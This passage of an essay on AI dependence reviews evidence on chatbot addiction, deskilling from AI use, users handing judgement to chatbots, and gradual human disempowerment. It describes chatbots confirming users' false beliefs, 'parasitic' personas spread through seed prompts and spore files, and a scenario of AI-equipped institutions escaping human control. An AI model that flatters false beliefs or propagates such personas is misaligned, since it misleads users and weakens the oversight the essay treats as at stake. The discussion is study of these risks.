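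What the 74 meant by dependence is more useful than their number. On the existing scales, they did not score as dependent as a group. They used chatbots more often than the other participants, and their typical answer was to agree strongly that chatbots made their lives easier. But when Milton and colleagues asked whether they used chatbots to manage their feelings, the typical answer was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants thought of AI dependence as a mixture of constant use, efficiency and handing tasks over, none of which has to be compulsive.

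Representative surveys avoid the bias of volunteer samples, but the main ones so far have asked mostly about use. The American non-profit Common Sense Media surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 13 per cent used one every day. Most of the users still spent more time with real friends. To measure addiction, a survey would have to ask a random sample whether they had tried and failed to cut down and what they had given up to use AI, and clinicians would have to interview some of them to check the answers. This is not especially difficult, and researchers have done it for older habits.

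### Gambling, games, alcohol and tobacco

Gambling is the closest comparison, because it involves no drug. *The Prevalence of Gambling and Problematic Gambling* (Tran and colleagues, 2024) pooled surveys from 68 countries and estimated that 46 per cent of adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.4 per cent, or about 3 per cent of gamblers, had a gambling problem. The rate of problem gambling depends heavily on the product, and it was nearly 16 per cent among people who played online casino games or slots. If chatbots are similar, an average over all users could hide a much higher rate on a few companion apps.

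*Global Prevalence of Gaming Disorder* (Stevens et al., 2021) combined 53 studies and estimated the disorder's prevalence at about 3 per cent. The figure fell to about 2 per cent when only the studies with better samples were included. Poor sampling had inflated the estimate by about half, even in a field with decades of surveys.

The World Health Organization estimates that 7 per cent of people aged 15 and over had an alcohol use disorder in 2019, and that about half of those were dependent. More than half of the world's adults don't drink, so the rate of the disorder among drinkers is roughly one in six.

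If ChatGPT were as hazardous as gambling, 3 per cent of its weekly users, or 36 million people, would have a serious problem. That would put a heavy, lasting burden on psychiatric care, but the other 97 per cent of users would still be able to stop. OpenAI's figure of 0.15 per cent is a twentieth of the gambling rate, though the two are hardly comparable, because the gambling rate comes from a questionnaire about the past year and OpenAI's figure from signs of attachment in a single week's messages.

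Tobacco shows that a habit can spread much further. In 1948, 82 per cent of British men smoked. *What Proportion of People Who Try One Cigarette Become Daily Smokers?* (Birge et al., 2018) found that more than two thirds of people who had tried a cigarette went on to smoke every day, at least for a while. Most daily smokers find it hard to quit. So compulsive use came close to universal among men in one rich country. Cigarettes were cheap and legal, they fitted into a working day, and their worst effects took decades to appear. All of this could be true of chatbots too, but nobody has shown that anything near two thirds of the people who try a chatbot end up using it compulsively.

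### What a super-drug would need

Turchin and Denkenberger asked what a "super-drug" would need in order to endanger civilisation. It would have to act worldwide, over a lifetime, and on a large part of the population. They then listed eight features:

1. It consists of knowledge, or needs only things that are easy to get.
2. It is simple to use.
3. It leads users gradually to higher doses.
4. It gives users a reason to spread it.
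5. Its long-term harm is not obvious.
6. It looks harmless at first.
7. It overwhelms society's means of controlling it.
8. It comes with an ideology that justifies using it.

Chatbots easily meet some of these conditions. Anyone with a phone can use one for free, and using it takes no more skill than sending a text message. They meet the condition of seeming harmless at first even better. Turchin and Denkenberger contrast heroin, which nearly everybody knows is dangerous, with the first pill of a prescribed painkiller. A child's first conversation with a chatbot is more like the pill, since it is likely to be about schoolwork such as fractions.

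However, access to chatbots can be restricted. The earlier comparison was to a practice that people can pass on by word of mouth, such as the choking game, in which teenagers cut off their own air for a brief high, and no government can confiscate such a practice. The most capable chatbots run in data centres that belong to a few companies, and a court could order one shut down within hours. Models that anyone may download are harder to withdraw. A ban on companion chatbots would therefore probably remove the best ones and leave the second best on people's own computers.

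A drug that killed quickly would frighten people away, and one that killed very slowly would give society time to adapt. The danger lies between these, when a habit becomes widespread before anyone recognises what it does. This makes the speed of AI adoption worrying. In *OpenAI*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz quotes the company's consumer product lead as saying that ChatGPT went from 1 billion weekly users to 1.2 billion in 60 days. The best trials of how chatbots affect their users lasted four weeks, so they could not have detected a harm that takes five years to develop. But people were worrying loudly about chatbot addiction within three years of ChatGPT's release, much sooner than critics raised concerns about cigarettes.

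Escalation is the criterion that chatbots meet least well. Turchin and Denkenberger had in mind drugs like tianeptine, an antidepressant that produces more euphoria at each higher dose and that Russia restricted for this reason. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, people liked a moderately warm chatbot best and were put off by the warmest. Such a peak is reassuring because, as Turchin and Denkenberger explain, people settle on their own near the level they like best when anything stronger feels like too much. But warmth is only one part of a chatbot's appeal, and nobody has run the same test on flattery, or on a story that a model adapts to one reader's tastes for months.

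It is too early to judge whether chatbots would overwhelm attempts at control, the way alcohol did in the United States during Prohibition. A chatbot company, unlike a distiller, can change its product overnight for everyone who already has it. OpenAI said that an update had cut ChatGPT's bad responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80 per cent. That is the company's assessment of its own model, and it covers what the chatbot wrote, not whether anyone became less attached.

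### Users who pass it on

One unusual case seems to have both of the remaining features, a reason to spread the habit and an ideology to justify it, though these sound the least likely for software. Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay about users who believed they had "awakened" a conscious character in their chatbot. These characters had much in common, including a recurring spiral theme, and Lopez calls the loose creed around them Spiralism.

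Users spread the characters in two main ways. Some posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in somebody else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few and found about half worked. Others posted "spores", longer files that describe one character so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025 and a surge that April, mostly among people using GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time.

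Lopez compares the characters to parasites because users spread them, and many of them reinforced those users' false beliefs. One reader, commenting under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, suggested a simpler explanation, that people may post a character's file out of misguided altruism because they think it is a conscious being in danger of deletion. This explanation doesn't require the character to have a strategy. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, proposes a way to test the comparison. Parasites under strong selection diversify as they adapt to different hosts. If the characters still have much the same imagery and attract the same sort of followers in late 2026, selection among them has probably been weak.

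Users recruit other users under either explanation, so which one is right hardly matters for how far the habit could spread. That depends on how many people could be recruited, and Lopez's material gives no rate. The people most affected tended to be heavy users of psychedelics or cannabis, to have a mental illness or a brain injury, or to have an existing interest in mysticism, although Lopez also found grandmothers and successful programmers among them. Many cases seemed benign. The dates also suggest that one version of one model set off the surge. If so, the habit depended on a product that its maker could withdraw.

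So chatbots match the list on access, simplicity and first appearance, match it partly on hidden harm, and do not clearly match it on the rest. The list also leaves out how many of the people who try a product will be susceptible, so a product could have all eight features and still addict only one person in 30. Turchin and Denkenberger were aware of this problem. They point out that most people never try hard drugs, despite knowing about them and being able to get them, and they thought video games could not be catastrophic because millions play and only a few are harmed. These remarks support their larger concessions that stimulating reward is very unlikely to cause extinction by itself and that societies have so far coped with their addictions.

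### How use spreads without craving

Most people who take up AI don't crave it, and some use it only to keep up with competitors. A translator might start using it because a nearby agency does and now charges half as much. Within a year every agency in town uses it, prices have fallen, and the translators earn no more than before. Any translator who went back to working without AI would lose her clients. Similarly, when every job applicant can produce a tailored letter in a minute, employers receive five times as many letters, and an applicant who spends an evening on hers is worse off than before.

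Friends can have the same effect as rivals. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this in a social media experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much the students would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. An economist would normally conclude that the apps make their users better off by about those amounts.

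The researchers then asked about a case in which the other participating students at the same university would leave too. Instead of requiring payment to leave, users would now pay an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, off TikTok, and $10 to have everyone off Instagram. By this measure, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users would have been better off if the app did not exist. They kept using it because being the only one to leave would have been worse than staying.

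The students had reason to answer honestly, because their answers could decide what they were paid and whether they had to leave the platform. The result doesn't carry over directly to chatbots, for two reasons. Four weeks without TikTok at one university is a small change compared with a world that never had it. Social media also depends on other people using it, whereas a chatbot can fix a spreadsheet even if nobody else has one. The translator, for example, doesn't value the product only because others have it. Where people compete for marks, jobs or customers, however, the trap looks much the same, and the same experiment would work. Researchers could ask students how much they would need to be paid to write their essays without AI for a term, and then ask again on the condition that the whole class did so.

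A trap like this could lead nearly everyone to use AI without anyone being addicted, but it weakens the case that people would be unable to stop. The students in the experiment wanted to get out and would have paid to do it, so they would have supported a rule that bound everyone. But an addict may break a rule he voted for. The trap could still make compulsive use more common by exposing more people to AI. Someone who would never have sought out a chatbot may have to use one at work and, if they are among the few who are susceptible, start using it compulsively.

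### A toy model of spread

A simple model, borrowed from the study of epidemics, helps to show what near-universal use would take. Let u be the share of people who use AI, and let m be the share who are immune, meaning that they will never use it whatever others do. Users draw in the remaining people at a rate β, and they quit at a rate γ. Then

du/dt = β × u × (1 − m − u) − γ × u.

The first term is large when there are many users and also many people left to recruit. The second is the number who quit, and they can be drawn in again later. Use levels off when the two terms are equal, which happens at

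u = 1 − m − γ/β.

The lasting share of users is 1 minus the immune share minus the quitting rate divided by the uptake rate (γ/β). If the result is below zero, the habit dies out. When uptake is 20 times quitting, γ/β is 0.05, so 95 per cent of people end up as users if nobody is immune, and 75 per cent do if a fifth are immune. Doubling the uptake rate, to 40 times quitting, raises the 75 per cent only to 77.5. Once a habit spreads much faster than people drop it, the lasting share of users depends almost entirely on how many people are immune.

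These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's growth figures cannot replace them because the company announces totals, which do not separate the number of people who joined from the number who left.

Immunity is also fixed in the model, but the translator's case shows why it may not be in reality. She could refuse AI while a tenth of her competitors used it, but not when all of them did. Suppose that a fifth of people would refuse if nobody else used AI, and that this share falls linearly to zero as use becomes universal, so that m = 0.2 × (1 − u). With uptake still 20 times quitting, the lasting share is about 94 per cent instead of 75, close to the 95 per cent it would be if nobody were immune.

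A model of compulsive use, rather than use in general, would have to treat everyone who can use a chatbot for years without getting hooked as immune. If chatbots resemble gambling, that is about 97 per cent of users, and no rate of uptake could push the lasting share of compulsive users above 3 per cent. Social pressure can lead people to start using chatbots, but it is much less clear that it can make them unable to stop.

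### People who would not get hooked

The objection from human variety is that this immune share is large and will stay large. Turchin and Denkenberger mention that differences in dopamine receptors make some people less prone to addiction. They also cite a suggestion that people can interrupt a cocaine binge to eat and sleep, while other primates have much less control and rats have none. Inherited resistance is clearer with alcohol. About a third of people in East Asia carry a gene variant that makes them flush and often feel ill when they drink, and these carriers are much less likely than others to become dependent on alcohol.

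Tastes vary as well. Shen and colleagues' roleplayers spent their nights in fictional worlds that many people would find boring. Turchin and Denkenberger think variety is a protection, since a person with many pleasures to choose from is unlikely to give them all up for one. This argument was more convincing when each pleasure was a separate product. A chatbot can tell one person a detective story, flirt with another and listen patiently to a third, so different tastes may lead to the same app. But offering more kinds of pleasure does not guarantee that everyone will be susceptible to one of them.

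Cultures also differ in how they respond to addictive things. Alcohol has been cheap and available for thousands of years, and most adults in the world still don't drink, many of them because their religion forbids it. France built customs around wine, while vodka devastated some of the native peoples of the far north. Some societies would probably welcome AI companions, and others would find them shameful. But alcohol reached different places at different times and in different forms, whereas a few companies sell much the same chatbots almost everywhere. A country can ban them, but it doesn't have centuries to develop customs for using them.

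Together, these points make it very unlikely that everyone will become addicted to AI. Defenders of the argument can reply that humanity could lose control of its future even if only a majority of people, or only those who make decisions, were dependent on AI.

For a majority of people to use AI compulsively, compulsive use would have to be about as common as smoking was among British men in 1948. Addiction to gambling, gaming and alcohol has been far less common than that, and OpenAI's figures for attachment are lower still. Even a dependent majority would not necessarily vote to stay dependent. A student who wants his phone to cut him off at midnight would presumably vote for a law requiring phones to offer that option.

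The reply looks stronger for decision-makers, because there are fewer of them. If each member of a 100-seat parliament has a 3 per cent chance of being compulsive, independently of the others, the chance that more than half are is almost zero. Even at 40 per cent each, it is only about 2 per cent. Independence is the weak assumption. Members work the same late hours, rely on the same software, and copy what works for their colleagues, so if one got hooked on a product, the others would be more likely to as well. But the AI use that spreads through an office is drafting and looking things up, which seldom featured in the Reddit posts about addiction. It is easy to imagine a cabinet that can no longer write a speech without AI. It would be dependent for the same reason as the translator, but there is no evidence yet that its members would be unable to stop if they decided to.

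In the late 1940s, 82 per cent of British men smoked, so most ministers, judges and doctors must have been smokers, and many of them could not have quit easily. The country continued to govern itself because nicotine had not harmed their ability to read a report or change their minds. Richard Doll, for example, was a smoker when he and Austin Bradford Hill began investigating lung cancer, and he quit when he saw their results.

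## What heavy reliance does to people's skills and judgement

Unlike nicotine, AI could weaken the judgement of the people who govern, because people use it for tasks such as reading reports and weighing them up. This can happen through ordinary reliance, without any craving. An official who has a chatbot summarise every report, because it is quick and usually right, gets no practice at finding weak points in them.

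Reliance can weaken judgement in three ways. People can lose a skill, as a retired interpreter gradually loses her Portuguese. They can fail to learn it at all. Or they can keep the skill but stop using it to check the machine, like a taxi driver who knows the town but follows his satnav to a bridge that closed last week. The driver can recover by paying attention, and the interpreter probably by practising for a few months. Someone who never learned needs a teacher, and there might be no teachers left after a generation in which nobody learned.

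Most skills can disappear without affecting collective control. Steering a society takes a fairly small set: judging evidence, working out what one values, planning ahead, and supervising experts well enough to notice their mistakes. A parliament could govern well even if none of its members could do long division, but if none of them could tell whether a budget forecast was plausible, they would have to believe whoever produced it.

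### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their centres had introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The share of these unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after.

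A fall of six percentage points could mean missed cancers. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that nobody randomised the doctors or the patients. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else may have changed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is quicker to record than the adenoma detection rate but less well validated. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the software and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For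 inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors had kept their skill but were using it less. A doctor used to the software drawing a box around each polyp may search less actively without it.

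The Norwegian trial does not rule out some loss of skill, though. For experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about a quarter in the odds of finding a polyp to a small rise. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, and improvement from that practice could have hidden some deskilling. Neither study followed doctors long enough to show the effects of using the software for twenty years.

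### Learning with the answers to hand

The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because researchers have randomised who gets help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, covering about 15 per cent of the maths curriculum in three grades. Some students used GPT Base, a tutor that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which was designed to protect learning by, for example, giving hints instead of answers. On practice problems, students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than students without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better. When everyone then took an exam without help, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm.

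These students failed to learn some of the term's maths, which is different from losing a skill they already had. The result doesn't show whether they caught up later, and a worried school could switch to the other tutor.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment on 52 programmers, most of whom had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, Trio, which is used to write programs that do several things at once. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

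The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Of all the questions in the quiz, these come closest to testing the skill needed to supervise an expert. Someone can have an AI write a payroll program without remembering every command, but she needs to notice if it pays everyone twice in months with five Fridays.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

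| How they used the AI | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it do everything | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions and ended by handing over the work | 22 min | 35% |
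| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

The AI group had only 26 people, so each row describes a handful of them. They also chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have been more curious. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure how much anyone would remember a year later. The volunteers used GPT-4o in a chat window. Programmers now use agents that write and test whole programs, and may get less practice than the volunteers did.

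AI can also help people learn. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person ahead of more than four fifths of the others. The people in this trial practised themselves, whereas many of the students with GPT Base had let the AI do the work. That probably explains the difference in results, but the review warns that these experiments randomised the kind of AI people had and did not control how hard they thought.

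In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, people who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. This gap may have arisen because weaker solvers were the ones who asked. But people's results with AI overestimated how well they would do without it, so a manager who sees only assisted work could easily miss that a new employee has learned very little.

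A fall in average skill matters less if the people whose judgement counts most keep learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose records showed stronger signs of AI replacing practice improved more slowly. The study found no such link among users on the rosters of two elite competitions, the ICPC and the IOI. A likely reason is that these competitions ban AI, so people who have used it in place of practice fail to qualify. The study is observational, but it suggests that a society could keep producing experts while average skill fell, as long as it kept some tests that people had to pass without AI.

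### Whether people still check

The evidence on critical thinking in general is weaker. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. Neither survey can show that AI caused the difference, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. Checking less may also be a good use of time when the tool is reliable.

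In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how well radiologists check AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to read breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers assessed about 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent. They presumably still had the skill to read the scans but didn't use it fully when the suggestion was wrong. Because the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong, the results are little guide to how many errors go unnoticed in a hospital.

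FutureEd's *From the Field* quotes the worry that "cognitive surrender" could be spreading from maths homework to "writing, science, everything". So far this is a guess, because none of the experiments tests whether a population is getting worse at judging evidence. They cover polyp detection, algebra, coding and puzzles, over periods from an hour to a couple of years.

### What people hand over in real conversations

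Researchers choose the tasks in an experiment, and people might never choose to give up the same kind of judgement themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people actually ask for by analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer site for Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

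They call a person disempowered in a situation if she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. Since a transcript seldom reveals someone's values, they mostly measured the potential for each of these:

- *Reality distortion*: the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
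- *Value judgement distortion*: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether her boyfriend is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets the AI make or script a personal decision, for example by sending a break-up message that it wrote.

These categories correspond closely to judging evidence, forming values and planning. To protect privacy, the team used AI models to read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard with only four levels.

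Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases of each were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted a message. They found these in about 1 conversation in 2,100 for beliefs and 1 in 5,600 for actions. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

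About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about health and of those about society and culture. The share was below 1 per cent for software development, which came up in some 40 per cent of all conversations. According to Anthropic's summary, it was about 3 per cent for legal and government matters. People therefore handed over their judgement mostly in private life.

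The researchers also recorded four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe attachment to the AI appeared in about 1 in 1,200, severe reliance on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. The more severe these conditions were, the higher the potential for disempowerment tended to be. Some heavily reliant users asked Claude about nearly every step of their day, including whether to shower or eat first.

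The study treats each conversation separately, so these rates don't show how many people are affected. Suppose users have five conversations a day, or 1,825 a year. If every conversation carried the same 1 in 1,300 chance of severe reality distortion, about three quarters of these users would experience it at least once within a year. But if the cases came from a few users who have them every day, almost everyone else would never experience one.

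Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. If newer models make fewer plain errors, fewer people will complain about errors, and conversations about personal troubles will make up a larger share of those rated. The sharpest rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase was gradual, and the researchers do not attribute it to any one cause.

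Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that posed a moderate or severe risk to their judgement. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's script or moral verdict, and some of these users wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who had adopted a false belief continued to rate the conversation highly, presumably because they still believed it. This is a problem for developers who train models on ratings. In a test, one of the scoring models used in training neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged replies that put users' judgement at risk.

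The users asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and Claude told them, so according to Anthropic they weren't passive victims of manipulation. People who make the wider argument fear this kind of handing over of judgement, but Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that the study doesn't show that anyone's abilities declined. A person can send a message that misrepresents her while still being able to write an honest one, and a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars loses no control over his life if he has GPS.

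### Enfeeblement and the tipping point

The idea that delegation could weaken a whole species is older than these studies. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika called this weakening enfeeblement. They expected organisations to hand control to AI to keep up with faster rivals, leaving people little reason to acquire knowledge or skills. This worry is mostly about people who never learn. A teenager is unlikely to spend ten years becoming a tax lawyer if no firm will ever hire one.

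Krook extends the worry from work to the rest of life. On his account, AI becomes better than people at a wide range of decisions, and people delegate more of them because they are tired or because the results are better. Eventually it makes no sense to rely on human judgement, since anyone who decides for themselves ends up worse off. Institutions then come to prefer AI's decisions, and people gradually lose the ability to think critically, make decisions, and even care for one another.

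Krook's clearest example is driving. He cites insurance data in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. If a car with that record refused to take you to your best friend's birthday party because the roads were wet, you would find it hard to argue that you knew better. Krook compares the end result to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, an arrangement in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's money and life choices, as happened to the singer Britney Spears from 2008 to 2021.

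A small model shows why this could be a tipping point instead of a gentle slope. Let h be the chance that a person makes a good decision unaided, a the chance that an AI does, and v the extra value she places on deciding for herself. She delegates when

a > h + v.

If h is 0.80 and v is 0.05, she starts to delegate when the AI passes 0.85. If years without practice then reduce h to 0.65, she will take her decisions back only if the AI falls below 0.70. If its maker cuts costs and the AI slips to 0.75, she will keep delegating, although she used to be better than that herself.

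The numbers are invented, and the trap depends on two assumptions. One is that h falls, though the Norwegian trial did not find this for polyps. The other is that v is small. But a chess player chooses his own moves even though his phone could choose better ones, because choosing them is the point of the game. Many people may feel the same about whom to marry or how to bring up their children. Krook's argument is most convincing for decisions that people find tedious, which include many of those involved in governing a country.

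### Writing, calculators and satnavs

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects that the invention of writing will make people forgetful. The king was partly right, since hardly anyone now memorises an epic poem. But writing also made societies far more capable by allowing people to keep accounts, compare laws, and learn from strangers who had died centuries earlier.

Later tools have a similar record. In a 2003 review of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington compared pupils who had used calculators in maths lessons with pupils who hadn't, and found that calculators did not harm their skills, even when they took tests without them. Satnavs do seem to do some harm. In a 2020 study of 50 drivers, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When the researchers retested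 13 of them three years later, the heavier users had declined more. Yet no country has become harder to govern because its citizens are worse at finding their way. The Turkish students' poor exam results may also turn out to be a real loss that doesn't matter much.

Earlier tools such as calculators left judgement to the user, who had to decide which numbers to multiply and whether the answer made sense. An AI model can do both. A minister can ask it which figures matter, whether a forecast is plausible, and whether she should trust the AI that produced the forecast. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that people who use AI as a crutch may never build the skills they need to use it well.

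Flying is a useful test case because cockpit automation took over some of the pilot's thinking as well as the handling of the plane. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising when an instrument had failed. So the skills that suffered most were the ones pilots need to supervise the automation. However, flying became much safer over the decades in which cockpits were automated.

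More reliable machines can make up for weaker supervision. Suppose an AI adviser makes five serious mistakes in every 100 recommendations, and a minister's staff catch three of them, so two get through. If the staff become less skilled and catch only one, four get through. But if a better adviser makes only one serious mistake in 100, fewer get through than at the start, even if nobody checks.

This works for mistakes that anyone would recognise from their consequences, such as a bridge that falls down. It works much less well for mistaken aims. If an adviser recommends a pension reform that is technically sound but favours the old over the young more than voters would want, the reform may never visibly fail. Someone has to notice that the country is pursuing the wrong goal, and they cannot do that if their own idea of the goal came from the same adviser.

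People have long relied on the judgement of priests, newspapers, doctors and friends. But those advisers disagreed with one another, and a person who distrusted one could go to another. If millions of people consult the same few AI models, the same mistake might mislead them all at once. Asking a second model would help only if it didn't share the first one's faults.

Airlines deal with the problem by regularly sending pilots to a simulator to practise for automation failures. A hospital could do the same by having its doctors perform some examinations without AI and checking their results. It is less clear who would test whether ministers or voters can still recognise a bad forecast.

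## How personal dependence could weaken control over economies, governments and culture

A society can contain millions of dependent people and still control its own affairs, as Britain did with its smokers. Personal dependence can weaken collective control only if its effects spread from private life into workplaces, governments and culture.

Dependence on AI at work is one way people could lose control of institutions. Sharma and colleagues, who studied how people hand their judgement to Claude, consider what would happen if teams of people and AI made choices at odds with human values but still outcompeted people working alone. Suppose two agencies bid to run a city's housing list. At one, caseworkers debate which family most needs a flat. At the other, caseworkers approve whatever order the AI proposes and process three times as many cases. If the city hires the second agency, the AI's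 criteria for who deserves a flat become city policy without anyone having chosen them. Sharma and colleagues add that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself. If the caseworkers would have settled on the same order after thinking about it, approving the AI's order only saves time.

Personal dependence on AI could also weaken people's bargaining power. People can influence an institution partly because they can threaten to withhold something it needs. AI could make institutions need people less, and dependence on AI could make people's threats less believable.

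### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because none of them could run without people. Voting and consumer choice are the obvious means of control, but both would be much weaker if these systems didn't need people. A government that ignores an election may face a general strike, and it would need soldiers willing to break the strike.

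AI could remove the need for people in the economy first. If a machine does a job more cheaply than a person, firms that keep human staff lose business to firms that don't. Most people would then be unable to earn a living from wages, and strikes would hurt only the strikers. Firms would replace managers next, because waiting for a person to read and sign everything slows the firm down.

The state could also come to depend less on its citizens. It could collect its revenue from a few AI companies instead of millions of wage earners, and software could do the work of its clerks and inspectors. Rulers have long had to worry that their troops would refuse to fire on a crowd, but Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could prevent a revolution.

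Culture has needed people to make it and pass it on. A creed that left its followers too ill to work or raise children tended to die out with them. Once the economy no longer needs human workers, ideas that make people unproductive can spread without that check. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the paper makes a great point here, though he criticises most of it in his rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*.

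Kulveit and colleagues worry that culture made by machines could exploit weaknesses in human psychology. AI-driven superstimuli are the extreme case. A novelist can write only a limited number of books and has to guess what readers will like. An AI system could write a million stories, keep the ones that people cannot put down, and produce variations on those. This could happen even if no one wanted people hooked, as long as the stories that hold attention are the ones that get copied.

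The losses could also reinforce one another. For example, a government that gets most of its tax revenue from AI companies might avoid upsetting them by relaxing a rule that a person must review automated decisions. The companies could then replace more staff and pay an even larger share of the taxes. They might also produce most of what people read, including articles that describe human review as slow and unfair. Voters who might have objected would have less money to campaign with and hear fewer reasons to try. Control over the economy, government or culture would be difficult to regain because people would normally use their influence over the other two to do it.

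The closest real evidence comes from rentier states, which the paper discusses. These states live on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over a much longer period and found that becoming reliant on oil did not make them more authoritarian. Norway had a working democracy before it found oil and still has one. The need for taxes therefore seems to be one of several things that support democracy. Oil is also an imperfect comparison with AI, because a government with oil money still needs people to serve as soldiers, whom AI might replace.

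One reader of the version on LessWrong, an internet forum, wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims from Kulveit and colleagues. The complaint is fair but hard to satisfy, because no society has yet tried to run without needing its people.

### Exit and voice

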